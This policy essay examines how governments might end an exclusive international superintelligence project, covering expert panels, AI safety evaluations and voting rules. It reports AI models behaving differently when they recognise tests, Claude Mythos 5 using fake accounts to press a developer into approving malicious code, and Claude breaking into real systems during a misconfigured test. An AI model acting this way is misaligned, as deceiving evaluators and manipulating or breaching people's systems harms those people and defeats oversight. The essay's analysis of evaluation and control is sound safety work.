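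Finally, governments could dissolve the project. If they did so but kept the ban, nobody could develop the most advanced AI. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a narrower ban, on superintelligence alone. If governments instead lifted the ban and kept the project, it would become one competitor among several, probably with a long head start. Dissolving the project would also raise practical problems that none of the proposals addresses. Under Forethought's plan, the organisation owns its models and its investors expect a return, so somebody would have to buy or inherit the models. MAGIC's scientists would sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left, and these agreements would also have to end for outsiders to benefit from their experience.

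### Whether the project is any safer than its rivals

An obvious objection to exclusivity as a whole is that if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, an international project does not know either, and a treaty that lets it try only moves the danger. Scher and colleagues come close to this objection when they write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, has since urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

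Supporters of a single project reply that part of the danger comes from competition. Hausenloy and colleagues note that safer designs may be slower to develop and less capable, which they call a "safety tax". A company with rivals loses customers if it accepts these drawbacks, whereas a monopoly can accept them and can also pause development. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time, while AI was rapidly improving itself, could be "hugely valuable". A single project would also have fewer sites for thieves to attack.

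How much a monopoly reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on whether developers' risks are independent. Suppose each of ten developers of superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, because they come from separate accidents and security failures, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and a monopoly would reduce it to 2 per cent. If the 2 per cent is instead the chance that a method they all rely on has a hidden flaw, then either all ten fail or none do, and the total risk is 2 per cent whether there are ten developers or one.

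The reply therefore works well for the risks of haste, accidents and theft, but it is weak when all developers share the same ignorance. A monopoly helps with shared ignorance only if it actually stops when it cannot prove that its systems are safe. MAGIC promises to stop, but by then its member states would have spent a great deal of money and would be hoping for large benefits.

The reply also makes exclusivity harder to end. If competition is part of the danger, a project that has built a safe system has not shown that its competitors would do the same. Miotti's condition has this gap because it would require evidence only about the agency's own abilities. Governments that lifted the ban based on that evidence would bring back the competitive pressure that had justified it.

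Before ending the monopoly, decision-makers would need to know how the safe method compares with the unsafe one in expense, speed and performance. If it is just as cheap and works just as well, developers have little reason to avoid it. If it adds a year to every project, some will skip it unless inspectors can catch them. The Montreal Protocol had the same problem on a smaller scale when some manufacturers in China used CFC-11 illegally because it was cheap.

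### Questions for evidence and questions for governments

Some of the questions governments would need to answer are factual, at least in principle, even if experts cannot yet answer them. Others depend on what people want, and more research would not settle them. Each way of ending exclusivity raises both kinds.

| Decision | Questions that evidence could answer | Questions that it could not |
|---|---|---|
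| License other developers | Can inspectors tell what a licensee is training? Can licensees protect their models from theft? | Which countries and companies should get licences? Should the project have a say in licensing its own competitors? |
| Release models or methods | What harm could a malicious user do with them? Would the methods also strengthen unsafe systems? | Who should get them first, and at what price? Are the benefits worth a step that nobody can reverse? |
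| Lift the ban | Can others build such systems safely while competing? Can anyone detect a dangerous project in time to stop it? Are defences against misuse in place? | How much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it? |
| Dissolve the project | Can inspectors confirm that no secret copies of its models remain? Would its safety research continue elsewhere? | Who should own its models, computers and profits? Who should hold the power it held? |

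The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because words such as "safe" combine them. Finke considers having an expert council estimate a single number, such as the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years if development resumed. He objects that governments might accept the experts' competence and still disagree with their verdict. A government might worry more about mass unemployment than the council did, or be more or less cautious.

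Suppose the council found that lifting the ban would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 2 per cent, but would bring cures for several major diseases ten years sooner. Two governments could accept this finding and still vote differently. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction plainly unacceptable, and most people would probably agree. Fewer would agree about a 1 per cent chance, and governments could not determine by measurement how much risk to accept.

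AI companies have begun to use similar language. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposed that developers should have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before they pass each new threshold of capability (quoted in Downes 2026). Downes, who writes about learning technology, dismisses this in a commentary of the same title as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the requirement would be a real restriction if somebody enforced it. But experts can test only whether a safeguard works, while its sufficiency depends on how much remaining danger people will accept, and somebody has to be responsible for that choice.

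Governments could separate the questions by making the choice first. They might agree, for instance, to license other developers once inspectors could detect nine out of ten prohibited training runs, and leave the experts to report whether inspectors had reached that level. This would make it harder for either side to change the condition after seeing the results, but people would try to manipulate whether it was met. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the letter of a condition regardless of its purpose, and opponents of opening might try to keep it from being met. If the condition was a period without serious AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident.

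The test for methyl bromide exemptions let the applicant government alone judge whether a market disruption was "significant". An AI agreement that required only that development be "safe enough" could leave a similar gap, and whoever decided what the phrase meant would be making the political decision.

Evidence helps least with the question of who should hold power. Forethought, which favours a project, lists concentration of power among its main hesitations. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent such concentration. Scher and colleagues warn that, without a ban, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Experts can report how many organisations can build the most advanced systems and who controls them, but they have no special authority on how many there should be.

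The answer to this question can also conflict with the safety findings. A panel might conclude that the project was still safer than any likely group of competitors. Governments could accept this finding and still vote to end the project's exclusivity because they had come to fear the project, or its largest member, more than they feared an accident.

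## Could an expert panel judge whether AI development is safe to open?

Even if governments decided how much risk to accept, a panel would still have to establish difficult facts: whether the project's systems do what their developers intend, whether other developers could achieve the same while competing, and whether inspectors would catch a developer that cheated. No existing body has this job, though several do parts of it.

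### The bodies that already assess AI

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 governments and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the text. They summarise existing research and do not recommend policies. In the second edition, they warned that testing models before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

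The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Secretary-General proposed 40 experts from those who applied, and the Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026. IISD reports that they come from countries including Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. They elected Bengio as one co-chair, according to the United Nations. The other is Maria Ressa, whom the United Nations' *Panel Members* describes as a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Bengio leads both efforts, which suggests that few people have the standing for this work.

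The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", much like TEAP's. All 40 members co-wrote its first report, which came out on 1 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The panel is to report every year and issue shorter briefs in between. Because the General Assembly appointed it, the panel has an authority that an evaluator invited by a company lacks. But it covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks, and a General Assembly resolution cannot make a company open its systems to the members. A panel that depends on published research could not certify a project whose most important work was secret.

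National institutes work more directly with the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government offices whose technical staff test models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. They also advise their own governments. For an international project, these national ties would be a weakness as well as a strength, because other members might not trust a finding by one powerful state's institute.

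The most detailed public assessments of a single developer come from METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Companies invite METR in and negotiate what it may see. Its work on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the closest existing test of the panel's task.

### Safety without a unit

Ozone scientists can check a government's reported figures against atmospheric measurements because both can be expressed in tonnes. The safety of an AI system has no such unit, so assessors make an argument about it and others judge whether the argument is sound.

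Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe, pervasive faults it does not know about are very unlikely. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an assessment of the current models. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if that claim were wrong.

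All this produces a rating in words. Anthropic raised the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change shows that the company became more worried, but not by how much, or whether another assessor would mean the same thing by "low".

METR published a review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concluded that the risk as of July was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

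Evidence that a system is safe because it cannot do very much would be of little use to a panel on exclusivity. Such a system becomes less safe as it improves, and exclusivity would cover the most capable systems anyone could build. The panel would need evidence that alignment methods or safeguards work on those systems, and METR found Anthropic's case weakest on that point.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This matters because a panel cannot interpret a clean test result without knowing how good the test is. Suppose a panel starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and its test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the test catches only 30 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance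 to about 15 per cent.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a gas being sampled, an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In a March review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about this, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

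A recent dispute between AISI and Anthropic shows how hard the problem is to settle. During an AISI test, the model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training would mean there is less danger, but the results might look the same if the newer models had only become better at recognising tests and behaved no better elsewhere.

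Developers have other methods, but each has a limitation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it detects problems only after the model is in use.

Testing also works poorly for rare problems. If a model completes 10,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million similar tasks in real use would produce 30,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in real use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

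A more ambitious approach is to calculate the failure rate from the model's internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, is working on this. The researchers would track the structures that form inside a model during training, use them to predict its behaviour mathematically, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without having seen one. This would give a panel something like the weighted tonne, a number that two experts could calculate separately and compare. But Winer calls the method a "hoped-for pipeline", and the researchers still have to develop most of its parts.

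### Who would be left to judge

TEAP's industry members come from rival companies and can challenge one another, but an exclusive AI project would have no competitors. Most people with direct knowledge of the most advanced systems would work for the organisation under review, and they might lose their jobs, status and influence if it lost its exclusive rights.

Outsiders would also fall behind. Under a ban, a university researcher could not build such systems, so after five years their practical experience would be five years out of date. MAGIC would make this worse by banning departing scientists from similar work.

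At present, an assessor can at least compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. If one company reports far fewer problems than three others with similar systems, an assessor knows to examine that company more closely. If there were only one project, an assessor would have no others to compare it with.

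Independent experts are difficult to find even now. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR itself says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

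Gyges is right about authority, but a treaty could fix that by giving a panel rights that the project could not revoke. The social ties are harder to avoid in such a small field, though they have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings. METR (2026), for example, found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR reviewed those too. Like TEAP's report on HFC-23, this is some evidence of integrity, but we can infer little from either case about how these bodies would behave if their findings could end a project worth trillions.

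One workable arrangement might be a small full-time panel that member governments appoint and pay for. Its own technical staff would work on the project's computers, because they would need hands-on experience to keep up. Project scientists could answer questions and correct errors but would have no say in the findings. Keeping them off the panel would lose some expertise, but TEAP can safely have insiders as members only because they come from rival firms.

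### Access by permission

Scientists in South Korea can measure emissions from eastern China without China's permission. AI assessors have no comparable method. Anyone can test a model that a company sells, but only the company can grant access to an unreleased one. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had such a model, "Model 2", with no plans to release it. Under exclusivity, the most important systems might never be released. An outside observer might see a data centre and estimate its electricity use, but could not tell from that how the model inside behaved.

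METR's assessments in 2026 show how much an evaluator's conclusions depend on access. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an external connection. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy for METR to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

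For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The October review of misalignment was even narrower, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it removed nothing.

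Anthropic then went much further, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. This is probably the best existing model for a panel's access, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily. A founding agreement would have to require such access.

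Having to give data to outside reviewers can lead a developer to find problems itself. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The test instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering data for METR, staff found a fourth case in records the search had missed.

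The same episode shows how much a panel would have to take on trust. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for closer examination. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 400 working years. Anthropic instead used Claude, which found no other case as serious. A panel would also have to use AI to examine records on this scale, and if it used the project's own models, it would be relying on the systems under investigation.

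### What the public could read

The ozone panels publish the data behind their findings, except for commercial secrets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

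One known difference between the public and private texts is that the public statement about research speed, though defensible, sounded more certain than Anthropic was. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

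Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This reason would be stronger under exclusivity, because the ban would exist to prevent outsiders from developing such systems. Almost any detail about how the project's models work could help someone evade the ban, so the project could use this reason to hide evidence that was merely embarrassing. The panel, not the project, would therefore have to decide what to withhold. Governments might also let a few cleared experts from each member state read the full version, so that delegates would not have to vote on a conclusion that none of their advisers could check.

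### Four years and three months

A four-year assessment cycle suits chemicals that stay in the air for decades, but it would be far too slow for AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the earlier pace, four years would bring as much progress as eight years did before, and the plausible range implies between about five and twelve years' worth.

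Even a review that takes a few months can arrive late. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's misalignment review came out more than three months after that date, when METR had already assessed Mythos 5.1. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models had posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is much less useful if assessors confirm it 16 weeks later.

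The UN panel plans yearly reports with briefs in between, which is better but would still leave long gaps. A panel on exclusivity could publish a full assessment each year, update it just before any vote, and put an expiry date on its findings. It would have one advantage over METR, because a project without competitors could stop training while the experts caught up and not fall behind a rival.

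This would help with the project's own models, but once other developers could build advanced systems, they would soon have ones the panel had never seen. The panel might do better to assess whether a safety method works across many kinds of model, much as the first ozone technology panel judged whether industry could manage without CFCs rather than inspecting every factory. But Anthropic warns that important properties of models might change suddenly as the models grow, so a method could work on every existing system and fail on a larger one.

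### What a panel could still settle

An expert panel could be useful even before anyone can measure safety exactly. Without one, governments would hear mainly from the project and its would-be competitors, and neither would have much reason to point out the weaknesses in its own case.

A panel can also narrow a dispute without ending it. METR and Anthropic agree that the risk from the July models was low, but they disagree about how well the evidence supports this and whether the models had crossed a particular threshold. AISI and Anthropic agree on how the newer models behaved but disagree on the cause. These disagreements are better than a general argument about whether AI is dangerous, because researchers can design experiments to resolve them.

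A panel could answer some questions without a theory of alignment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. An inspector with access to the company's systems could have checked whether the filters were running in an afternoon. A panel could also establish whether the project's safeguards were switched on, whether thieves could copy its models, and whether a licensed developer had reported all its computers.

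Governments could help by setting thresholds in advance. A developer that sets its own can change them, as Anthropic did with two of its thresholds in the August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the company had also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends such changes as necessary for flexibility. A threshold based on an outdated test may indeed be worse than none, but the project should not be the one to change it. If the panel thought a threshold no longer measured the right thing, it could explain why and leave the change to governments.

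The ability to detect secret training runs is probably the best thing to set a threshold for, because a panel could test it directly. The panel could have trusted teams carry out small prohibited runs without telling the inspectors, then count how many the inspectors found. If they found every one, the following numbers of test runs would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they detect at least a given share of such runs.

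| Share of runs that inspectors must be able to detect | Hidden runs needed, if inspectors find them all |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

With a 90 per cent threshold, for example, inspectors who detected only nine runs in ten on average would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 29, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The exercise would be weaker evidence if the trusted teams hid their work badly, because a government with a large budget and its own intelligence service would hide a run better. The exercise would still give delegates a number that both the project and its opponents could try to reproduce.

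On alignment itself, the panel would often have to answer that it could not tell. The founding agreement should allow that answer, because experts who must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will be tempted to present a guess as a finding. The methyl bromide committee's "noted" category was a similar answer, and governments soon rejected it. An AI panel would need the right to decline to give a verdict, and to publish a list of the evidence that would change its answer.

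## Designing the vote that would end exclusivity

Governments would have to vote on whatever an expert panel found. The founding agreement would need to settle in advance how much the finding counts, how many votes are enough, what happens without a decision, how soon the result takes effect and whether governments can reverse it. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol covers most of these points, but the parties have used it almost entirely to tighten controls, whereas a vote to end exclusivity would lift one.

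### Why the direction matters

If the parties had ended CFC production a few years too early, companies would have paid for conversions that could have waited, and the parties could have allowed more production at their next meeting. Waiting too long would have been worse, since CFCs stay in the air for decades, but the parties could still have made the cut at a later meeting and limited the damage.

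Governments that opened AI development too early might be unable to reverse the decision. A later vote could not recall model weights that a company had published, or erase what engineers had learned by building a system. If one of the new developers lost control of a superintelligence, everyone might die before governments could vote again.

A mistaken refusal also does harm that governments cannot undo. People would die of diseases that wider development might have cured, and the project would have more time to entrench itself. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. If it became more powerful than all of them together, they could no longer end its exclusivity, whatever the agreement said.

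Opening too early is probably still a worse mistake than opening too late, because governments that wait too long can correct the error while they control the project. But they might lose that control, so an agreement that only made opening difficult would also be dangerous.

### What the losing side would have to do

A party that lost an ozone vote would have to do something other governments can check, such as importing less of a refrigerant. If members voted to lift the AI ban, a losing member that did not host the project would not have to take any action and could keep a ban at home. But it would have to tolerate development elsewhere, and neither its own ban nor leaving the agreement would protect its population from a catastrophe that began in another country. The argument that states consent to such votes when they join is therefore weaker here than it was for CFCs.

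A host that lost the vote would have to stop treating outside developers as criminals and, depending on the decision, might also have to share models or accept competitors that inspectors had licensed. The agreement should spell out these duties, because a host could accept the result and still keep it from having any effect. If an AI agreement copied the ozone treaty's clause allowing stricter national measures, a host with a chip industry could refuse to export AI chips and call the refusal a safety measure. Other members would then be allowed to build advanced AI but would lack the computers to do it. A duty not to obstruct lawful developers would therefore have to cover export controls as well as sabotage.

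### Advice or a precondition

The parties to the Montreal Protocol need an expert assessment before they adopt an adjustment, but they do not need the experts' approval. *Taking control* (2023), a companion to the MAGIC proposal, proposes a stricter rule. Innovation would go ahead "once world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it was safe and beneficial, so governments could not open development without the experts' finding.

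Suppose, using invented figures, that opening would be dangerous, that the panel wrongly approves it 20 per cent of the time, and that governments wrongly agree with 30 per cent of those approvals. If both must approve, the chance of a wrongful opening is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if governments always follow the panel.

Now suppose that opening would be safe, and that the panel and governments make the opposite mistake, rejecting it, at the same rates. The panel approves 80 per cent of the time, and governments then agree 70 per cent of the time. Exclusivity ends in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, of cases. In the other 44 per cent, it continues even though ending it would be safe.

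If the finding were only advice, governments could also open development even if the panel refused. The last row of the table assumes that they overrule 5 per cent of refusals, whether or not the refusal is right.

| Rule | Wrongful opening, one attempt | At least one wrongful opening in five attempts | Wrongful delay, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments always follow the panel | 20% | 67% | 20% |
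| Panel and governments must both approve | 6% | 27% | 44% |
| The panel only advises | 10% | 41% | 43% |

Requiring both approvals, rather than always following the panel, lowers the chance of a wrongful opening by 14 percentage points and raises the chance of a wrongful delay by 24 points. If opening is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the extra vote is worthwhile when a wrongful opening is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful delay until the next vote. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible would put the ratio much higher.

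Letting governments overrule the panel does little good on these figures. It raises the risk of wrongful opening by four percentage points and lowers the risk of wrongful delay by only one, because a fairly reliable panel refuses much more often when refusal is right than when it is wrong.

As the figures for five attempts show, repeated votes raise the risk of ending exclusivity wrongly, because supporters of opening can try again after each failure and need to win only once. Repetition also makes wrongful delay less likely, since the chance of five wrongful refusals in a row is less than 2 per cent. An agreement could allow only one attempt a year and require new evidence each time.

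These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but they probably would not be, because a flaw in the tests that misled the panel once would probably mislead it again. The chance of a wrongful opening over five attempts would then be closer to 6 per cent than to 27, but wrongful refusals would repeat too, and some could last for decades. The 30 per cent figure also depends on governments judging the evidence for themselves. If security rules prevented delegates from reading most of it, they would have little basis for disagreeing with the panel, and the risk would move back towards 20 per cent.

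Another drawback of a precondition is that it gives the panel a veto, and therefore gives some power to whoever appoints its members. A panel that honestly answered "we cannot tell" for ten years would prolong the monopoly by that long. The agreement could limit this problem by requiring the panel's approval only for steps that governments cannot reverse, such as publishing weights or lifting the whole ban. For a licence that inspectors can withdraw, the panel's advice might be enough.

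### Thirty members, three hosts

Suppose the agreement has 30 members, three of which host the project. Copying the ozone formula unchanged would require two thirds of all votes, a majority of the hosts and a majority of the other 27 members. Two hosts could then preserve exclusivity forever, even if every other member voted to end it. If one host abstained, one vote against from another host would be enough, because one vote out of two is not a majority.

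The separate majority among the 27 would add nothing. If everyone votes, a proposal needs 20 votes. The hosts have only three, so at least 17 must come from the other members, which is already more than half of 27. The two-group rule's only effect would be to give the hosts a veto.

| Rule, if all members vote | Votes needed to end exclusivity | Smallest group, including every host it needs, that can stop it |
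|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 30 | 1 host |
| Two thirds, with a majority of each group | 20, including 2 hosts | 2 hosts |
| Three quarters | 23 | 3 hosts and 5 others |
| Two thirds | 20 | 3 hosts and 8 others |
| Two thirds of the non-hosts, with hosts excluded | 18 of 27 | 10 non-hosts |

The ozone formula requires separate majorities from two large groups that both have to make cuts. In the AI example, the same rule would protect three governments that profit from the arrangement under review. The published designs also favour the leading powers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto changes, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves open whether any other country would join them on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve a change, but this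 is true only if those governments agree.

An earlier draft proposed something closer to an ordinary international organisation. Its Article III gave each member of a partly elected council one vote. Most decisions required a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the director-general required two thirds.

Forethought's plan allocates votes by investment, which gives the United States enough votes to block decisions. The plan's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition. With nine founders, the condition would let any four of them block a decision too, including one the United States wanted. It would not help the other founders end the monopoly if the United States wanted to keep it.

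There are practical reasons to give hosts extra weight. They would have the computers, the staff and the police guarding the buildings, so a vote against all of them might achieve nothing. They might also refuse to join without a veto. Forethought defends the American majority by arguing that the plan has to be acceptable to Washington.

A plain two-thirds vote avoids a permanent host veto but would tempt the project to trade early access to its models for votes. The hosts would need eight allies to block a proposal, and such offers would easily attract them. The agreement could prevent these trades by fixing each member's share of the benefits in advance. A secret ballot would also make it harder to verify that a member had voted as promised, but citizens could not see how their own government had voted.

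One compromise would let the hosts delay a decision but not stop it. A proposal with two thirds of the votes but no majority among the hosts would wait a year, then pass if three quarters of all members supported it. Two hosts could use that year to present new evidence, but they could not keep the monopoly without allies. The required majority could also depend on the decision, with two thirds enough for a licence and three quarters needed to publish the weights of a powerful model.

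### What happens without a decision

The ozone schedule continues unless the parties change it. If exclusivity also continued by default, any group large enough to block a vote could keep the monopoly. Under a plain two-thirds rule, 11 of the 30 members would be enough.

Expiry by default gives the same blocking power to members who want exclusivity to end. Renewal would need 20 votes, so 11 members could end exclusivity by refusing, whatever the panel said. Expiry by default also reverses the overall error figures. Suppose renewal requires both a warning from the panel and a vote of governments, each with the same error rate as before. When opening is dangerous, the panel correctly warns 80 per cent of the time and governments then renew 70 per cent of the time, so exclusivity wrongly lapses in 44 per cent of cases. Wrongful delay falls to 6 per cent. Over five renewals, the chance of at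 least one wrongful lapse would be about 94 per cent.

An expiry date forces governments to meet but does not determine what they decide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties made it permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. According to Finke, the two governments agreed on the extension a month before the treaty was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed.

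Finke sees two further problems with a fixed date. Companies could prepare for the end of the restrictions and be ready to race on the first day. The date would also give lobbyists a single decision to concentrate on.

A third default would stop everyone from training stronger models. If members had neither renewed nor ended exclusivity by the deadline, the project would lose its right to train them, and the ban on others would remain. People could keep using existing systems. Hausenloy and colleagues already want MAGIC to stop building when it cannot prove its models safe, and this rule would apply the same idea to political deadlock. Both the hosts and their would-be competitors would have a reason to negotiate, because neither would get what they wanted by waiting. The original Montreal Protocol similarly used a default to protect the 1998 CFC cut.

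A country outside the agreement could catch up while the project was frozen. Finke considers this a realistic danger, and it would make the rule unwise unless nearly every country capable of advanced AI had joined. A freeze would also delay medical and economic benefits, so a small group might threaten one to win concessions. A freeze still seems better than letting a deadlock open AI development, because governments can end a freeze later.

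### How long to wait before opening

An ozone adjustment normally takes effect after six months, but the closest current proposal for AI has a shorter wait. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes pausing AI development but argues for legal speed limits. Under one of them, the developer of any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, a third to a half of the ozone interval, before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

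The six-month wait gives parties to the Montreal Protocol time to carry out a decision they have already made, while Amodei's is meant to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. A delay before opening AI development would need to serve both purposes. Governments would need time to set up licensing and inspections, and the panel would need time to check whether its finding still applied to the newest systems.

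Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for such research, much less than Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that if humanity were six model generations from losing control, six such waits would gain only 84 days. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days.

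Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic should not continue on a path it considers so dangerous, even with short pauses. Amodei replies in effect that people can build AI safely if they take enough care. Their disagreement matters less for a vote on exclusivity, because a member that thought ending exclusivity was likely to destroy the world should vote against it rather than accept a longer wait. For members that found the risk acceptable, the value of waiting would depend on what people did in the meantime.

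Another of Anthropic's delays is more encouraging on that point. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. A delay before opening could work the same way, with a list of tasks and another check at the end. The panel could suspend the decision if it found a new danger, but the agreement should limit how often it can do this, because repeated suspensions could also make exclusivity permanent.

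The delay also has to fit the rules on withdrawal. Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice so that they have time to respond if an outside country starts to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. But if opening took six months and withdrawal took four, an impatient government could leave and start building before the safeguards were ready. The notice period would have to be longer than the delay, except perhaps when an outside country is catching up.

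### Taking the decision back

Members could vote to restore the ban, but if that took 20 votes, 11 members could block it. Opposition would probably have grown, because countries that had been outsiders would by then have their own AI companies to protect. Restoring the ban should therefore be easier than lifting it. A simple majority of 16 might be enough, or the permission to develop could lapse every two years unless two thirds of the members renewed it. Some developers would invest less because of the uncertainty, but that is unavoidable if the decision is to stay reversible.

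Emergencies need a faster procedure than a meeting. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the computing limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the Executive Council's approval. A similar temporary limit would be suitable if ending exclusivity went wrong. It would be safer if the limit stayed in place until members voted to remove it, so that one government could not end it by refusing to agree.

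Legal power to restore the ban would be of little use if nobody could enforce it. *The Closing Window* (2026) says the aim is to preserve governments' ability to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to see further development as an unacceptable risk. If such a regime were adopted today, inspectors would focus on large training runs and leave existing models alone. Once catastrophically dangerous models existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, even on small groups of chips.

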